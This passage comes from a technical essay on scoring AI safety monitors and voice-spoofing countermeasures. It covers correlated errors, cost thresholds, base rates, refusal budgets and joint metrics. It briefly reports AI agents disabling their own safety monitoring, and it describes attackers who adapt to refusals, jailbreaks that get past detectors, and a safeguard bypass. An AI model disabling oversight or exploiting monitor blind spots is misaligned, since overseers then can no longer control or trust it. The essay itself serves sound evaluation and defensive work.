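The probes shared fewer mistakes because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers. (The researchers had trained the probes on labelled examples and had not trained the text answers, so this isn't an equal contest.)

Operators often hope to avoid shared mistakes by taking the monitor from a different model family. In the same experiment, pairing probes across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the rate of shared mistakes only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the rate was slightly higher across families than within them. An operator would probably gain more from an accurate monitor than from an unrelated one. However, these models judged fixed statements, and Gorbett and colleagues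 warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges what another has written.

Better models will not necessarily make it safer to assume that the stages fail independently. If two stages each fail on 10% of cases and their failures have a correlation of 0.28, both fail on 3.5% of cases, which is 3.5 times the 1% expected under independence. If each stage improves until it fails on only 1% of cases and the correlation stays the same, the system is much safer, but both stages still fail on 0.29% of cases, which is 29 times the 0.01% expected under independence.

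### When the errors offset each other

Two stages can also fail together less often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so their model replaces the variance with the covariance between the two patterns, which, unlike a variance, can be negative.

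Suppose that 80% of harmful cases are easy for both stages, 10% are hard only for the monitor and 10% are hard only for the guarded system. If each stage fails on 1% of the cases that are easy for it and 91% of those that are hard for it, each again fails on 10% of cases overall. But both fail on only 0.19% of cases. That is about a fifth of the 1% expected if their failures were independent, and less than a fortieth of the rate when the same cases were hard for both.

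If a spoofing countermeasure misses only crude voice conversions, its misses do little harm, because the verifier rejects most of these conversions. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a reviewer that misses deletions only where a backup exists. A developer could aim for such a monitor by training it mainly on cases the guarded system handles badly, even if this lowered the monitor's standalone score.

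*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes individual programs more reliable but possibly less diverse. Similarly, a company that tunes its chatbot and its filter on the same attacks might lower both error rates but leave both weak against the same new attack.

BELLS, a benchmark of misuse detectors by the AI safety centre CeSIA, contains a possible example of errors that offset each other. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that some specialised detectors recognised the templates of known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, but missed harmful questions asked directly. Two of them, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the direct questions in some highly dangerous categories. They would be of little use alone, but their misses would do little damage if the chatbot behind them reliably refused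 direct questions and was vulnerable only to jailbreaks.

BELLS also gives a reason not to count on this. The researchers gave each model a set of prompts to answer and separately asked it whether each prompt was harmful. Models often answered prompts they had flagged as harmful. Answers and judgments were inconsistent on about 30% of the prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on more than half for Mistral Large and Grok-2. These figures also include prompts that a model judged benign but refused, so they overstate how often the models answered what they had flagged. The researchers ran these tests in early 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

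This inconsistency is bad in a chatbot but useful to someone who builds a monitor. A second copy of the same model, asked only whether the request is harmful, can catch some of the requests that the first copy would fulfil, because identical models can make different errors on different tasks. The benchmark doesn't show how much harm such a pair would prevent, because the researchers didn't report how many harmful requests got past both.

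On legitimate tasks, it is better for the system and its monitor to fail on the same cases, because a task is lost if either one fails, whereas harm requires both to fail. Suppose a system fails on 10% of legitimate tasks and its monitor blocks 4%. If these errors are independent, the monitor blocks another 3.6% of tasks that the system would have completed. If the monitor blocks only tasks that the system would have failed anyway, there is no additional loss. When the same cases are hard for both, the cascade can therefore be less safe while the monitor disrupts less legitimate work. The dependence between errors on legitimate tasks may be weak in practice. In the tests of embodied agents, the completion rate calculated by assuming independence was within about one percentage point of the measured rate.

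### Errors that build up over steps and retries

Small error rates per action add up over a long task, as Gao's calculation for false alarms showed. With a false-block rate of 0.5% per step, a legitimate task of 100 steps has a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of being blocked at least once, if the errors are independent. Without retries, a single block stops the task. Similarly, an agent or attacker that makes ten independent attempts against a monitor with a 5% false-pass rate has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one through.

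Both figures depend on how the errors are spread over the tasks, even if the average rates per step stay the same:

| How the monitor errs | Legitimate tasks with a false block (0.5% per step, 100 steps) | Harmful goals with a false pass (5% per attempt, ten attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Independently each time | 39% | 40% |
| Only in a tenth of cases, at ten times the average rate | 10% | 10% |
| The same way every time within a case | 0.5% | 5% |
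| At most once in any case | 50% | 50% |

Clustered errors stop fewer legitimate tasks, but they repeatedly stop the same kinds of task. In the second row, 90% of users would never see a false block, and the other 10% could rarely finish a long task.

Clustering also makes single attempts at harm succeed less often, but it makes harm more likely to succeed when it requires several steps that must all pass. With three such steps and a 5% false-pass rate, a monitor whose errors are independent will miss all three about once in 8,000 times. But if the monitor wrongly concludes that the user authorised the work, it may pass every step for the same reason. In the extreme case, the whole sequence gets through 5% of the time. Extra checks by the same monitor add little protection against such a mistake.

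Whether a retry's outcome is independent of the first attempt depends on the fault. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight reran faulty programs from the radar study with slightly changed inputs. The chance of another failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Likewise, an AI monitor could give a reworded command the same verdict almost every time, or a nearly independent one. The operator can find out which only by testing retries.

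An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than any row of the table shows. Suppose the first attempt has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance rises by five percentage points after each refusal. At least one of the ten attempts then succeeds 97% of the time, but a single-attempt test would still give a false-pass rate of 5%. The guarded system can also change the monitor's error rate by interfering with it. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

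### Counting joint outcomes

An evaluator can avoid the independence assumption by running both stages on the same cases and counting what happens. In a test environment, the monitor can record its verdicts without blocking anything, so that the evaluator sees how every case would have ended. With 1,000 harmful cases, the example with shared hard cases would give roughly these counts:

| | No harm follows | Harm follows | Total |
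|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor would block | 883 | 17 | 900 |
| Monitor would pass | 17 | 83 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Separate tests give the evaluator only the totals, and an evaluator who assumes the errors are independent would predict ten harmful outcomes from them, whereas the joint test shows 83. The evaluator can use this count directly in the tandem cost, or divide it by the 100 passed cases to get the correct downstream harm rate. If the monitor records its scores as well as its verdicts, the evaluator can repeat the count at every threshold. The evaluator also needs a separate table for legitimate tasks, showing which blocked tasks the system would have completed.

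If a monitor only logs its verdicts and never blocks an action, the evaluator can't see what the agent does after a refusal. Where retries matter, the evaluator also needs runs in which the monitor blocks actions.

Two companies can do most of this joint scoring without sharing their systems. They agree on a set of test cases, and each reports its result on every case instead of an overall error rate. This is simplest when the monitor filters requests, because the filter and the system can receive identical text. A monitor that reviews an agent's actions needs recordings of what the agent did, which the agent's owner has to supply.

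If the companies will share only error rates, they can at least break them down by type of case. The evaluator multiplies the rates within each type and adds up the results. In the example, separate rates for easy and hard cases would give the correct 8.3%. However, the types must reflect differences that affect how often the models err, and Kohli's attempt to group cases by human disagreement shows that an obvious grouping may capture little of the dependence between errors.

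In deployment, nobody may know which cases were harmful. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that needs no answer key, for models that judge statements. The evaluator asks each model about a statement and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both, they share at least one mistake. On three of their datasets, this method proved that at least 2% to 11% of what two models agreed on was false. The real figures were higher, at 8% to 37%, because the method can't detect errors when both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

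Joint failures may be so rare that measuring their rate takes a very large test. If none occur in 100 harmful cases, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the joint rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmful cases without a joint failure. Multiplying the monitor's error rate by the system's gives an equally small number from a much smaller test, but only by assuming that the two fail independently, which the larger test would check. An evaluator who can't run the larger test can use the smaller of the two error rates as an upper limit on the joint rate, which holds however strongly the failures depend on each other.

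## Setting the costs and the assumed frequency of misbehaviour

Running a monitor and its guarded system on the same cases gives the error rates in the tandem cost. The calculation also needs the cost of a false block, the cost of harm and the prior, which is the assumed frequency of misbehaviour. Ordinary experience is a fair guide to the cost of a false block, but the cost of harm and the prior become harder to estimate as the harm gets rarer and worse.

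### What the errors cost

A detection cost can stand for lost money, a damaged reputation or dissatisfied users, as Kinnunen and colleagues noted in 2018. The cost of a false block depends mostly on what happens next. In Claude Code, it is usually one retry. When a safety filter stops a request to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable public models, a weaker model usually answers instead, so the user loses some quality. If a person has to examine each alarm, their time is part of the cost.

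Rough estimates are possible for everyday accidents. Suppose a false block delays a developer by two minutes, and a wrongly deleted branch delays ten colleagues by half a day each, or 2,400 minutes. One deletion then causes as much lost time as 1,200 false blocks. A company can check figures like these against its own incident log.

The cost formula assigns the same cost to the thousandth false block as to the first. This probably understates the cost of later blocks, because people who are interrupted often enough turn the protection off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips all checks. These users were avoiding manual prompts rather than a monitor's mistakes, but a monitor that often blocks legitimate work could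 well lead them to use the same setting.

A false pass can also hurt the operator far more than it hurts the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's tests, many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass gave an attacker little. But after learning of it, the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for all users from June 12 to July 1. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. The extra false alarms seem unjustified if only harm to the public counts, but they may be acceptable to a company that has just lost its product for almost three weeks. The evaluator therefore has to state whose costs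 the formula includes.

### One ratio decides the ranking

Without its constant term, the tandem cost of a monitor is

expected cost = a × P_block + b × P_pass

a = (1 − π) × S × C_block

b = π × D × C_harm

Here π is the prior, S is the share of legitimate tasks the system would complete without the monitor, and D is the downstream harm rate. Multiplying a and b by the same number changes every monitor's cost by the same factor, so the ranking depends only on b/a. Two evaluators will rank the monitors in nearly the same order if one thinks harm is a tenth as frequent as the other does, but ten times as costly.

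The costs also determine the best threshold. Suppose the monitor's score is a calibrated probability p, which means that of all the cases with a score of 1%, about 1% really are harmful. Blocking such a case is worthwhile if the expected harm, p × D × C_harm, is greater than the expected loss of work, (1 − p) × S × C_block. The monitor should therefore block whenever p exceeds

p* = S × C_block / (S × C_block + D × C_harm)

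If a block costs 1, harm costs 1,000, the system completes 90% of legitimate tasks, and 80% of passed harmful tasks end in harm, then p* is 0.11%. The monitor should therefore stop any task with more than a 0.11% chance of being harmful, even if the task is almost certainly innocent. If only 5% of passed harmful tasks end in harm, p* rises to 1.8%.

The prior does not appear in this formula because it is already part of p, and overlooking this is a common source of mistakes. If a developer calibrates a monitor on a test set that is half harmful, a score of 50% means that the evidence is equally likely from a harmful task and a legitimate one. Where only one task in 1,000 is harmful, the true probability that a task with this score is harmful is 0.1%. The operator can avoid the problem by using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the task is harmful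 than if it is legitimate, and blocking the task when this ratio exceeds a/b. With one harmful task in 1,000, a/b is about 1.1 for the riskier system above and 18 for the safer one.

Both versions of the rule assume that the downstream harm rate is the same at every score and that the scores stay calibrated on new data. In the speech challenges, scores often lost their calibration on new data.

### Why the prior is an assumption

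An operator can count the harmful actions that a monitor caught or that somebody noticed later, but not those that nobody noticed. The true frequency of each kind of case is therefore unknown. Kinnunen and colleagues call the prior subjective because it is a belief about how often each kind will occur.

It might seem possible to work backwards from the share of cases that the monitor flags, f, using

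π = (f − P_block) / (1 − P_block − P_pass)

If the monitor blocks 4% of legitimate tasks and passes 5% of harmful ones, and one task in 1,000 is harmful, it flags 4.091% of all tasks, and the formula correctly gives a prior of 0.1%. But a monitor that blocked 4.091% of legitimate tasks would flag the same share if no task were harmful. To tell the two situations apart, the operator would have to test the monitor on about 180,000 tasks confirmed as legitimate.

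A random audit of the tasks the monitor passed is more useful. If auditors examine 3,000 of them and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 is harmful, provided they recognise harm when they see it. The audit gives an upper limit on the frequency of harmful tasks, and the incidents already discovered give a lower limit, which may be very far below it.

The false-pass rate has a similar gap. Anthropic took its 52 real overeager actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set is small because an agent must first attempt something dangerous in real work, and someone must then capture and label it. The set excludes harmful actions that looked innocent to everyone, and the reviewing model may well do worse on those.

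### Most alarms about rare events are false

Monitor B, the stricter one in the earlier comparison, blocks 4% of legitimate tasks and misses 5% of harmful ones. If 100 of 100,000 tasks are harmful, it catches 95 of them and also blocks 3,996 legitimate tasks. Only 95 of its 4,091 alarms, or 2.3%, are correct. This share is the monitor's precision, and it depends heavily on the prior:

| Harmful tasks | Precision, strict monitor (4% false blocks, 5% false passes) | Precision, lenient monitor (0.5% false blocks, 30% false passes) |
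|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 96% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 19% | 59% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3% | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.24% | 1.4% |

The first row is what a developer would see on a balanced test set.

The base-rate fallacy is trusting an alarm because the detector is accurate, without considering how rare the event is. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer security in 1999, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. In his example, a computer system writes a million log records a day, and about 20 of them come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. When intrusions are this rare, a detector's false-alarm rate limits its usefulness much more than its ability to recognise attacks does. *Censorship Resistance* (2014) applies the same reasoning to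 governments that filter internet traffic. If a filter's false-alarm rate equals or exceeds the share of traffic that is forbidden, much of what it blocks is innocent, and sometimes almost all of it.

A monitor with low precision is still worth running if its precision is above the break-even probability p*. For the riskier system above, p* was 0.11%, so a monitor that is right in 2.3% of its alarms is easily worth running. For the safer system, p* was 1.8%, and the strict monitor is only just worth running.

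The calculation changes if people have to read the alarms. At five minutes each, 4,091 alarms would take about 340 hours to read, or 3.6 hours for every harmful task found. Reviewers would see 42 false alarms for each true one. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they answered more prompts, and reviewers who see so many false alarms would probably become careless in the same way.

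### The weights behind Gemini's probes

Developers seldom publish the costs they assume. An exception is the work of Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes read the internal activations of Google's language model Gemini. They pick each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates, with these weights:

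- 50 for blocking ordinary requests that have nothing to do with security
- 5 for missing attacks
- 2 for blocking "hard negatives", which are legitimate security questions that look like attacks

The weights reflect how rare attacks are and how much the team wants to avoid blocking ordinary users. The team accepts blocking a security question now and then.

Each weight combines the cost of an error with the frequency of the requests on which it can occur. An extra percentage point in the rate of false blocks on ordinary requests counts ten times as much as an extra point in the rate of missed attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, missing an attack is as bad as blocking 1,000 ordinary requests. If one in a million is an attack, missing one is as bad as blocking 100,000. Kramár and colleagues never separate cost from frequency, and they don't need to do so to choose a threshold.

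They reached the weight of 5 by trial. They had started with 1, which gave few false positives but let through a very large share of attacks. Their paper includes results for both weights, and the rankings differ a great deal:

| Classifier | Rank, misses weighted 5 | Rank, misses weighted 1 | Attacks missed in very long inputs, weight 5 | Same, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 1 | 8 | 6.06% | 6.06% |
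| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2 | 4 | 13.42% | 13.42% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 6 | 2 | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| The same design with 20 attention heads | 7 | 1 | 5.19% | 14.72% |
| Plain attention probe | 9 | 3 | 87.88% | 92.21% |

(The second ranking leaves out one probe, which was third in the first.)

The prompted language models give only a yes or a no, so their error rates stayed the same while the probes' thresholds changed. With the lighter weight, a probe that missed 92% of the attacks in very long inputs ranked just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro because it almost never blocked ordinary requests. That probe would be a poor choice to guard a model that accepts long inputs, so raising the weight from 1 to 5 seems sensible. But the team adjusted the weights after seeing the results they produced.

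The published totals don't match the stated weights. The paper gives each set of attacks a weight of 5, but the totals can be reproduced from the separate error rates with a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the total for Gemini 2.5 Flash would be about 3.1% instead of the published 2.04%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank fourth instead of second. Anyone using such a ranking should recalculate it with their own weights, which is possible here because Kramár and colleagues publish the error rate on every dataset.

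### Budgets instead of costs

Many developers avoid the question of cost by limiting false blocks and catching as much as they can within the limit. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this for filters that guard Anthropic's chatbot Claude against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. Their first prototype put robustness first and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could test it but not deploy it. For a later version, which covered chemical weapons, they tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within three limits:

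- at most 0.5 percentage points more refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats
- at most 5% false positives on single questions from WildChat
- at most 5 percentage points more refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful

On 5,000 real conversations, the new filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. False positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, so chemists would have fared worse than the average user.

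Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the best rule for this kind of problem in 1933. Among rules with the same false-block rate, the one that blocks the cases with the highest likelihood ratios catches the most. The operator starts with the cases that add the most to the catch rate relative to what they add to the false-block rate, and stops when the false-block rate reaches its limit. An operator who minimises expected cost blocks cases in the same order, but stops where the likelihood ratio falls to a/b, whatever the resulting false-block rate.

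A budget therefore implies a range for the relative costs of the two errors, even if nobody has stated them. At one threshold, the hypothetical monitor from the first section blocked 2% of legitimate actions and missed 15% of harmful ones. A stricter threshold blocked 8% and missed 8%, and a more lenient one blocked 0.4% and missed 45%. An operator willing to block at most 2% of legitimate actions would choose the middle threshold. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, that threshold has the lowest expected cost of the three only when a false pass costs between about 53 and 860 times as much as a false block. An operator who thinks a false pass costs 5,000 times as much has set the wrong budget.

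A budget is easier to agree on than a cost, and the operator can apply one without assuming how common attacks are. But a fixed budget doesn't respond to changes in the threat. If attacks become ten times as common, the threshold that minimises cost becomes stricter, while the threshold set by a limit on the false-block rate stays the same. A limit on the total number of alarms, such as the number that staff can read in a day, is worse because true alarms use up the capacity during a wave of attacks, and the monitor has to become more lenient when there is more to catch. Kramár and colleagues also tried hard limits on false positives and found them confusing, because the score jumped whenever a probe crossed a limit.

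A budget set on one kind of traffic may also yield a different refusal rate on another. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several newer filters for Claude to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, the systems they compared refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of queries. The final version flagged 0.05% in a trial alongside the live service from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026.

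Cunningham and colleagues contrast the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%. The two figures aren't really comparable, because the older one came from a sample of conversations, a different guarded model and a different set of rules. Their reconstruction of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries, so the new system reduced refusals by about a third. Testers also found serious vulnerabilities in the new system about a quarter as often per attempt.

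Even if a filter refuses only 0.05% of queries, most of its refusals may be mistakes. If one query in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and the filter caught every one, 2% of its refusals would be correct.

A budget can also limit the cost of running the monitors. In a study presented at NeurIPS 2025, Hua and colleagues look for the best way to combine several monitors when running them costs money.

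### Blocking more than necessary on purpose

Anthropic accepted many more false blocks when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. It set the filters to stop requests that it knew were probably harmless, with a much larger "safety margin" than at any earlier launch. Anthropic acknowledged complaints from many users that the safeguards were too broad. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to a weaker model.

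The margin was widest in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. The alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it improved the filter. A false block that sends a biology student to a weaker model is a small loss compared with having no Fable 5 at all, but a much larger one compared with having a precise filter, so the size of the loss depends on what the developer would otherwise have done.

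In August, Anthropic retrained the filter on more detailed rules, which cut the biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. It checked that the new filter still generally stopped harmful and dual-use requests. If that is right, most of the improvement came from a better detector rather than a new view of the costs. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

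Users care about knowing when they are blocked, as well as about a low false-block rate. Fable 5 also had safeguards against some requests about developing advanced language models, and at first users could not see when these took effect. Simon Willison's weblog quotes Anthropic's explanation that hidden safeguards could be narrower, with very few false positives, because attackers find them harder to probe. Anthropic then called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible. A hidden block can do more harm than an open refusal, since the user may rely on the weaker answer.

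### Can an invented catastrophe justify any monitor?

Critics of cost-based scores can object that nobody knows how much a catastrophe would cost, so an evaluator can pick a figure that gives the desired result. For the biology filter, suppose one request in ten million comes from someone able to build a weapon, answering that person leads to a catastrophe one time in 1,000, and the damage would be 10 trillion dollars. The expected harm is then 1,000 dollars per request, and blocking every biology question is worthwhile even if each block costs the user 100 dollars. If both probabilities are 100 times smaller, the expected harm is 10 cents and blocking every question does far more harm than good, yet no available evidence could rule out either set of numbers.

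If one monitor has fewer false blocks and another has fewer false passes, an evaluator can rank either first by changing the cost assigned to harm. But a monitor with more of both errors than another will rank lower whatever the costs, so the objection that costs can produce any ranking is slightly overstated.

One reply is that scores without stated costs contain implicit ones. David Hand showed in 2009 that the area under the curve is equivalent to an average of a detector's lowest achievable costs over many possible cost ratios, with weights that depend on the detector's own scores. Comparing two monitors by area therefore in effect weights the cost ratios differently for each. Peter Flach and colleagues answered in 2011 that the area has a consistent meaning if the operator picks thresholds without regard to costs. Few operators of safety monitors would want to do that, so Hand's criticism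 is still relevant to them. His criticism shows that the area under the curve is no more neutral than a cost function, but it doesn't make an invented cost for a catastrophe more credible.

A better reply is to show the results for a range of costs. The table does this for Claude Code's reviewer, using Anthropic's error rates for the fast filter alone and for the full pipeline, which blocks fewer actions and misses more harmful ones. The last column is based on one action in 10,000 being harmful, and gives the expected harm of letting such an action through as an equivalent number of false blocks.

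| b/a | Cheapest choice | Expected harm of one false pass, in false blocks |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.005 | no monitor | below 48 |
| 0.005 to 0.78 | full pipeline | 48 to 7,800 |
| 0.78 to 14 | fast filter alone | 7,800 to 140,000 |
| above 14 | block every action | above 140,000 |

The full pipeline is the best choice over a range of costs in which the largest is about 160 times the smallest. If a false block only causes a one-minute retry, the range runs from less than an hour of lost work to about 130 hours. Many ordinary accidents with a coding agent fall within that range, so the operator doesn't need to estimate their cost exactly.

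Chris Drummond and Robert Holte developed cost curves for such comparisons. The horizontal axis is b/(a + b), where a is the weight on false blocks and b is the weight on false passes. It runs from 0, where only false blocks matter, to 1, where only false passes do. A monitor at a fixed threshold is a straight line from its false-block rate on the left to its false-pass rate on the right. At each point on the axis, the monitor with the lowest line has the lowest expected cost.

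Decision-curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced for medical tests in 2006, puts the break-even probability p* on the axis instead. For a monitor, it amounts to asking how likely harm must be before the operator would want to stop a task. The curve shows the net benefit at each answer:

net benefit = (correct blocks − false blocks × p*/(1 − p*)) / all cases

When one task in 1,000 is harmful, the strict monitor has a positive net benefit for any p* below 2.3%, which is its precision. An operator who would let a task with a 3% chance of harm continue should therefore not run this monitor. Many people find it easier to decide whether such a task should continue than to put a price on harm.

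These curves work well for accidents that happen often enough to study, but much less well for catastrophes. In the biology example, two plausible-looking sets of guesses differed by a factor of 10,000, far wider than the range in which the full pipeline wins. A curve drawn over such a range will show several winners, so the evaluator still has to argue about which part of it applies. A decision curve also still needs a prior, because the number of correct blocks depends on how many harmful cases there are.

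The error rates are also least reliable where the stakes are highest. The boundary at 0.78 in the table depends on a difference of about five actions between the filter and the pipeline. If the difference had been three actions, the boundary would have been at about 1.4. Those actions were overeager commands by a coding agent, so they are weak evidence of how either configuration would handle a deliberate attempt at something much worse. An operator concerned about both kinds of harm needs a separate false-pass rate and weight for each, but a curve with one horizontal axis can vary only one weight at a time.

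## Joint scores without stated costs or separate stages

The t-DCF requires agreed costs and priors, and a system with two separate stages. In 2023 Kinnunen and colleagues proposed the tandem equal error rate (t-EER), which needs no costs or priors but still needs two stages. The architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF) followed in 2024. It still requires costs and priors but needs only one final score per call, so it also works for a system with no separate countermeasure.

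### Why two thresholds give a path

A single detector has one threshold and one point, the EER, where its two error rates cross. A cascade has two thresholds and three ways to fail. In the symbols used for the t-DCF, and with the same assumption of independent errors, the cascade's error rates are

T_reject = P_block + V_reject − P_block × V_reject

T_impostor = (1 − P_block) × V_impostor

T_spoof = P_pass × V_spoof

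These are the share of account holders it turns away, the share of ordinary impostors it lets in and the share of fakes it lets in. To get an equal error rate, the evaluator first has to combine the two kinds of wrong acceptance:

T_accept = (1 − ρ) × T_impostor + ρ × T_spoof

Here ρ is the share of fakes among the callers whom the bank should reject. The t-EER is the error rate at which T_reject equals T_accept, but many pairs of thresholds satisfy that condition. The tester can set the verifier's threshold to any value that is lenient enough, then adjust the countermeasure's threshold until the two rates match. Kinnunen and colleagues call the set of these pairs the t-EER path.

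They illustrated it with simulated scores for a verifier with an EER of 8% against impostors and 35% against fakes, and a countermeasure with an EER of 10%. The table gives three points on each of three paths for detectors with these error rates, calculated assuming that each class's scores follow a bell curve of the same width. The countermeasure's threshold differs from cell to cell, except in the middle row.

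| Account holders the verifier rejects | t-EER, impostors only (ρ = 0) | t-EER, half fakes (ρ = 0.5) | t-EER, fakes only (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 17.6% | 13.2% | 10.5% |
| 5.0% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 8.0% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 12.8% |

In the top row, the verifier is lenient and accepts about 21% of impostors. If every unwanted caller is an impostor, the countermeasure can balance the errors only by rejecting real voices at random, which brings the error rate to 17.6%. In the bottom row, the countermeasure does best against impostors by passing everything. The lowest point on the path therefore depends on ρ, so an evaluator who reported it would get a different result from a test set with a different mix of callers.

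The middle row is the same in every column because the cascade there lets in impostors and fakes equally often, so their average doesn't depend on ρ. This happens when

V_impostor / V_spoof = P_pass / (1 − P_block)

Requiring T_reject to have the same value gives a second equation, and two equations normally fix two thresholds. Kinnunen and colleagues call the common error rate the concurrent t-EER:

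concurrent t-EER = T_reject = T_impostor = T_spoof = P_pass × V_spoof

In the example, the countermeasure passes 14.1% of fakes and the verifier accepts 81% of them, so about 11.4% (0.141 × 0.81) get through. The cascade rejects the same share of account holders and accepts the same share of impostors.

### The t-EER on real voices

Kinnunen and colleagues tested the metric on the baseline systems of two speech challenges. One verifier had an EER of 1.63% when the unwanted callers were all impostors, 20.85% when half were fakes and 30.74% when all were fakes. When the verifier had a countermeasure in front of it, the concurrent t-EER was 2.28% for every mix they tried.

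On the 2021 challenge data, the t-EER changed the order of the baselines. Scored alone, B4 had a lower EER than B3 (8.66% against 9.26%), but its concurrent t-EER was higher (10.34% against 9.37%). A larger comparison paired three countermeasures with five verifiers. AASIST had the lowest EER of the three, 0.65%, while a countermeasure built on a self-supervised speech model had 1.08%. But the self-supervised countermeasure had a lower t-EER than AASIST with all five verifiers, including 0.95% against 1.18% with the most accurate one. The five results share the same recordings and countermeasure scores, so they are weaker evidence than five separate tests would be.

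These figures also assume that the two stages' scores are independent. On fakes, the correlations between those scores ranged from −0.40 to 0.37. They were positive for AASIST with every verifier and negative for the self-supervised countermeasure, so the latter's true advantage may be larger than the t-EER indicates.

### One final score for the whole system

The paper *a-DCF* objects that the t-DCF assumes a particular design, a cascade of two scored stages joined by an AND rule. Many newer systems don't work like this. Some add or multiply the two scores, some combine the internal representations of two networks, and some are a single network trained for both jobs. The a-DCF asks only for a final score that is high when the call is real speech from the account holder:

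a-DCF(t) = C_reject × π_holder × P_reject(t) + C_impostor × π_impostor × P_impostor(t) + C_spoof × π_spoof × P_spoof(t)

Here t is the single threshold, and the three P rates are the share of account holders the complete system rejects, the share of impostors it accepts and the share of fakes it accepts. Evaluators normalise the cost in the same way as the t-DCF of a whole cascade.

For the imaginary bank, the final error rates were 5.92% for account holders, 1.92% for impostors and 6% for fakes. Putting them into this formula gives 0.0875 again, or 0.15 after normalisation. The t-DCF gets these rates by multiplying the results of separate tests, whereas the a-DCF counts what the complete system did on each call. The a-DCF therefore needs no assumption about independence, but it requires the evaluator to run the whole system.

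A cascade can also produce a single score, which is the verifier's score if the countermeasure passes the call and minus infinity if it blocks the call. A blocked caller is therefore rejected at every threshold.

### Pooled error rates

Before the a-DCF, researchers often compared such systems by the SASV-EER, named after a 2022 challenge in spoofing-aware speaker verification. It treats impostors and fakes as a single class of callers to reject and computes the ordinary EER against it. *a-DCF* strongly discourages using it, because the result depends on how many of each the test set contains. The verifier whose EER rose from 1.63% to 30.74% shows how large the effect can be. In the 2022 challenge, about two thirds of the unwanted callers were fakes, but nobody had chosen that proportion to predict the calls a bank would receive.

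An a-DCF also weights impostors and fakes, but the evaluator states the weights, and they stay the same when the test set changes. The two metrics can rank systems differently. *ELEAT-SAGA* (Asali, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot, 2026) reports both for several systems that use a countermeasure's score to scale down the representation of a suspicious voice. With one verifier, a change in the training schedule worsened the SASV-EER from 7.77% to 8.22% but improved the minimum a-DCF from 0.1157 to 0.1082. The differences are small and may be partly chance, but a developer choosing between the two versions would have to decide which metric to follow.

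Scores from different test sets aren't interchangeable even when the priors are stated, because the attacks differ in difficulty. A cascade in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) scored 0.0457 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.4088 on ASVspoof 5, with the same costs and priors.

### Different designs on one scale

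*a-DCF* compares systems of several designs on the 2019 challenge data, using the imaginary bank's costs and assuming that 1% of callers are impostors. The table gives minimum costs for two assumed shares of fakes.

| System | SASV-EER | a-DCF, 5% fakes | a-DCF, 1% fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, scores combined (C1) | 0.13% | 0.0032 | 0.0060 |
| Two models, representations combined (C2) | 0.28% | 0.0067 | 0.0147 |
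| Cascade, countermeasure first | 0.76% | 0.0180 | 0.0382 |
| Single model S1 | 1.19% | 0.0222 | 0.0578 |
| Single model S2 | 1.25% | 0.0268 | 0.0417 |
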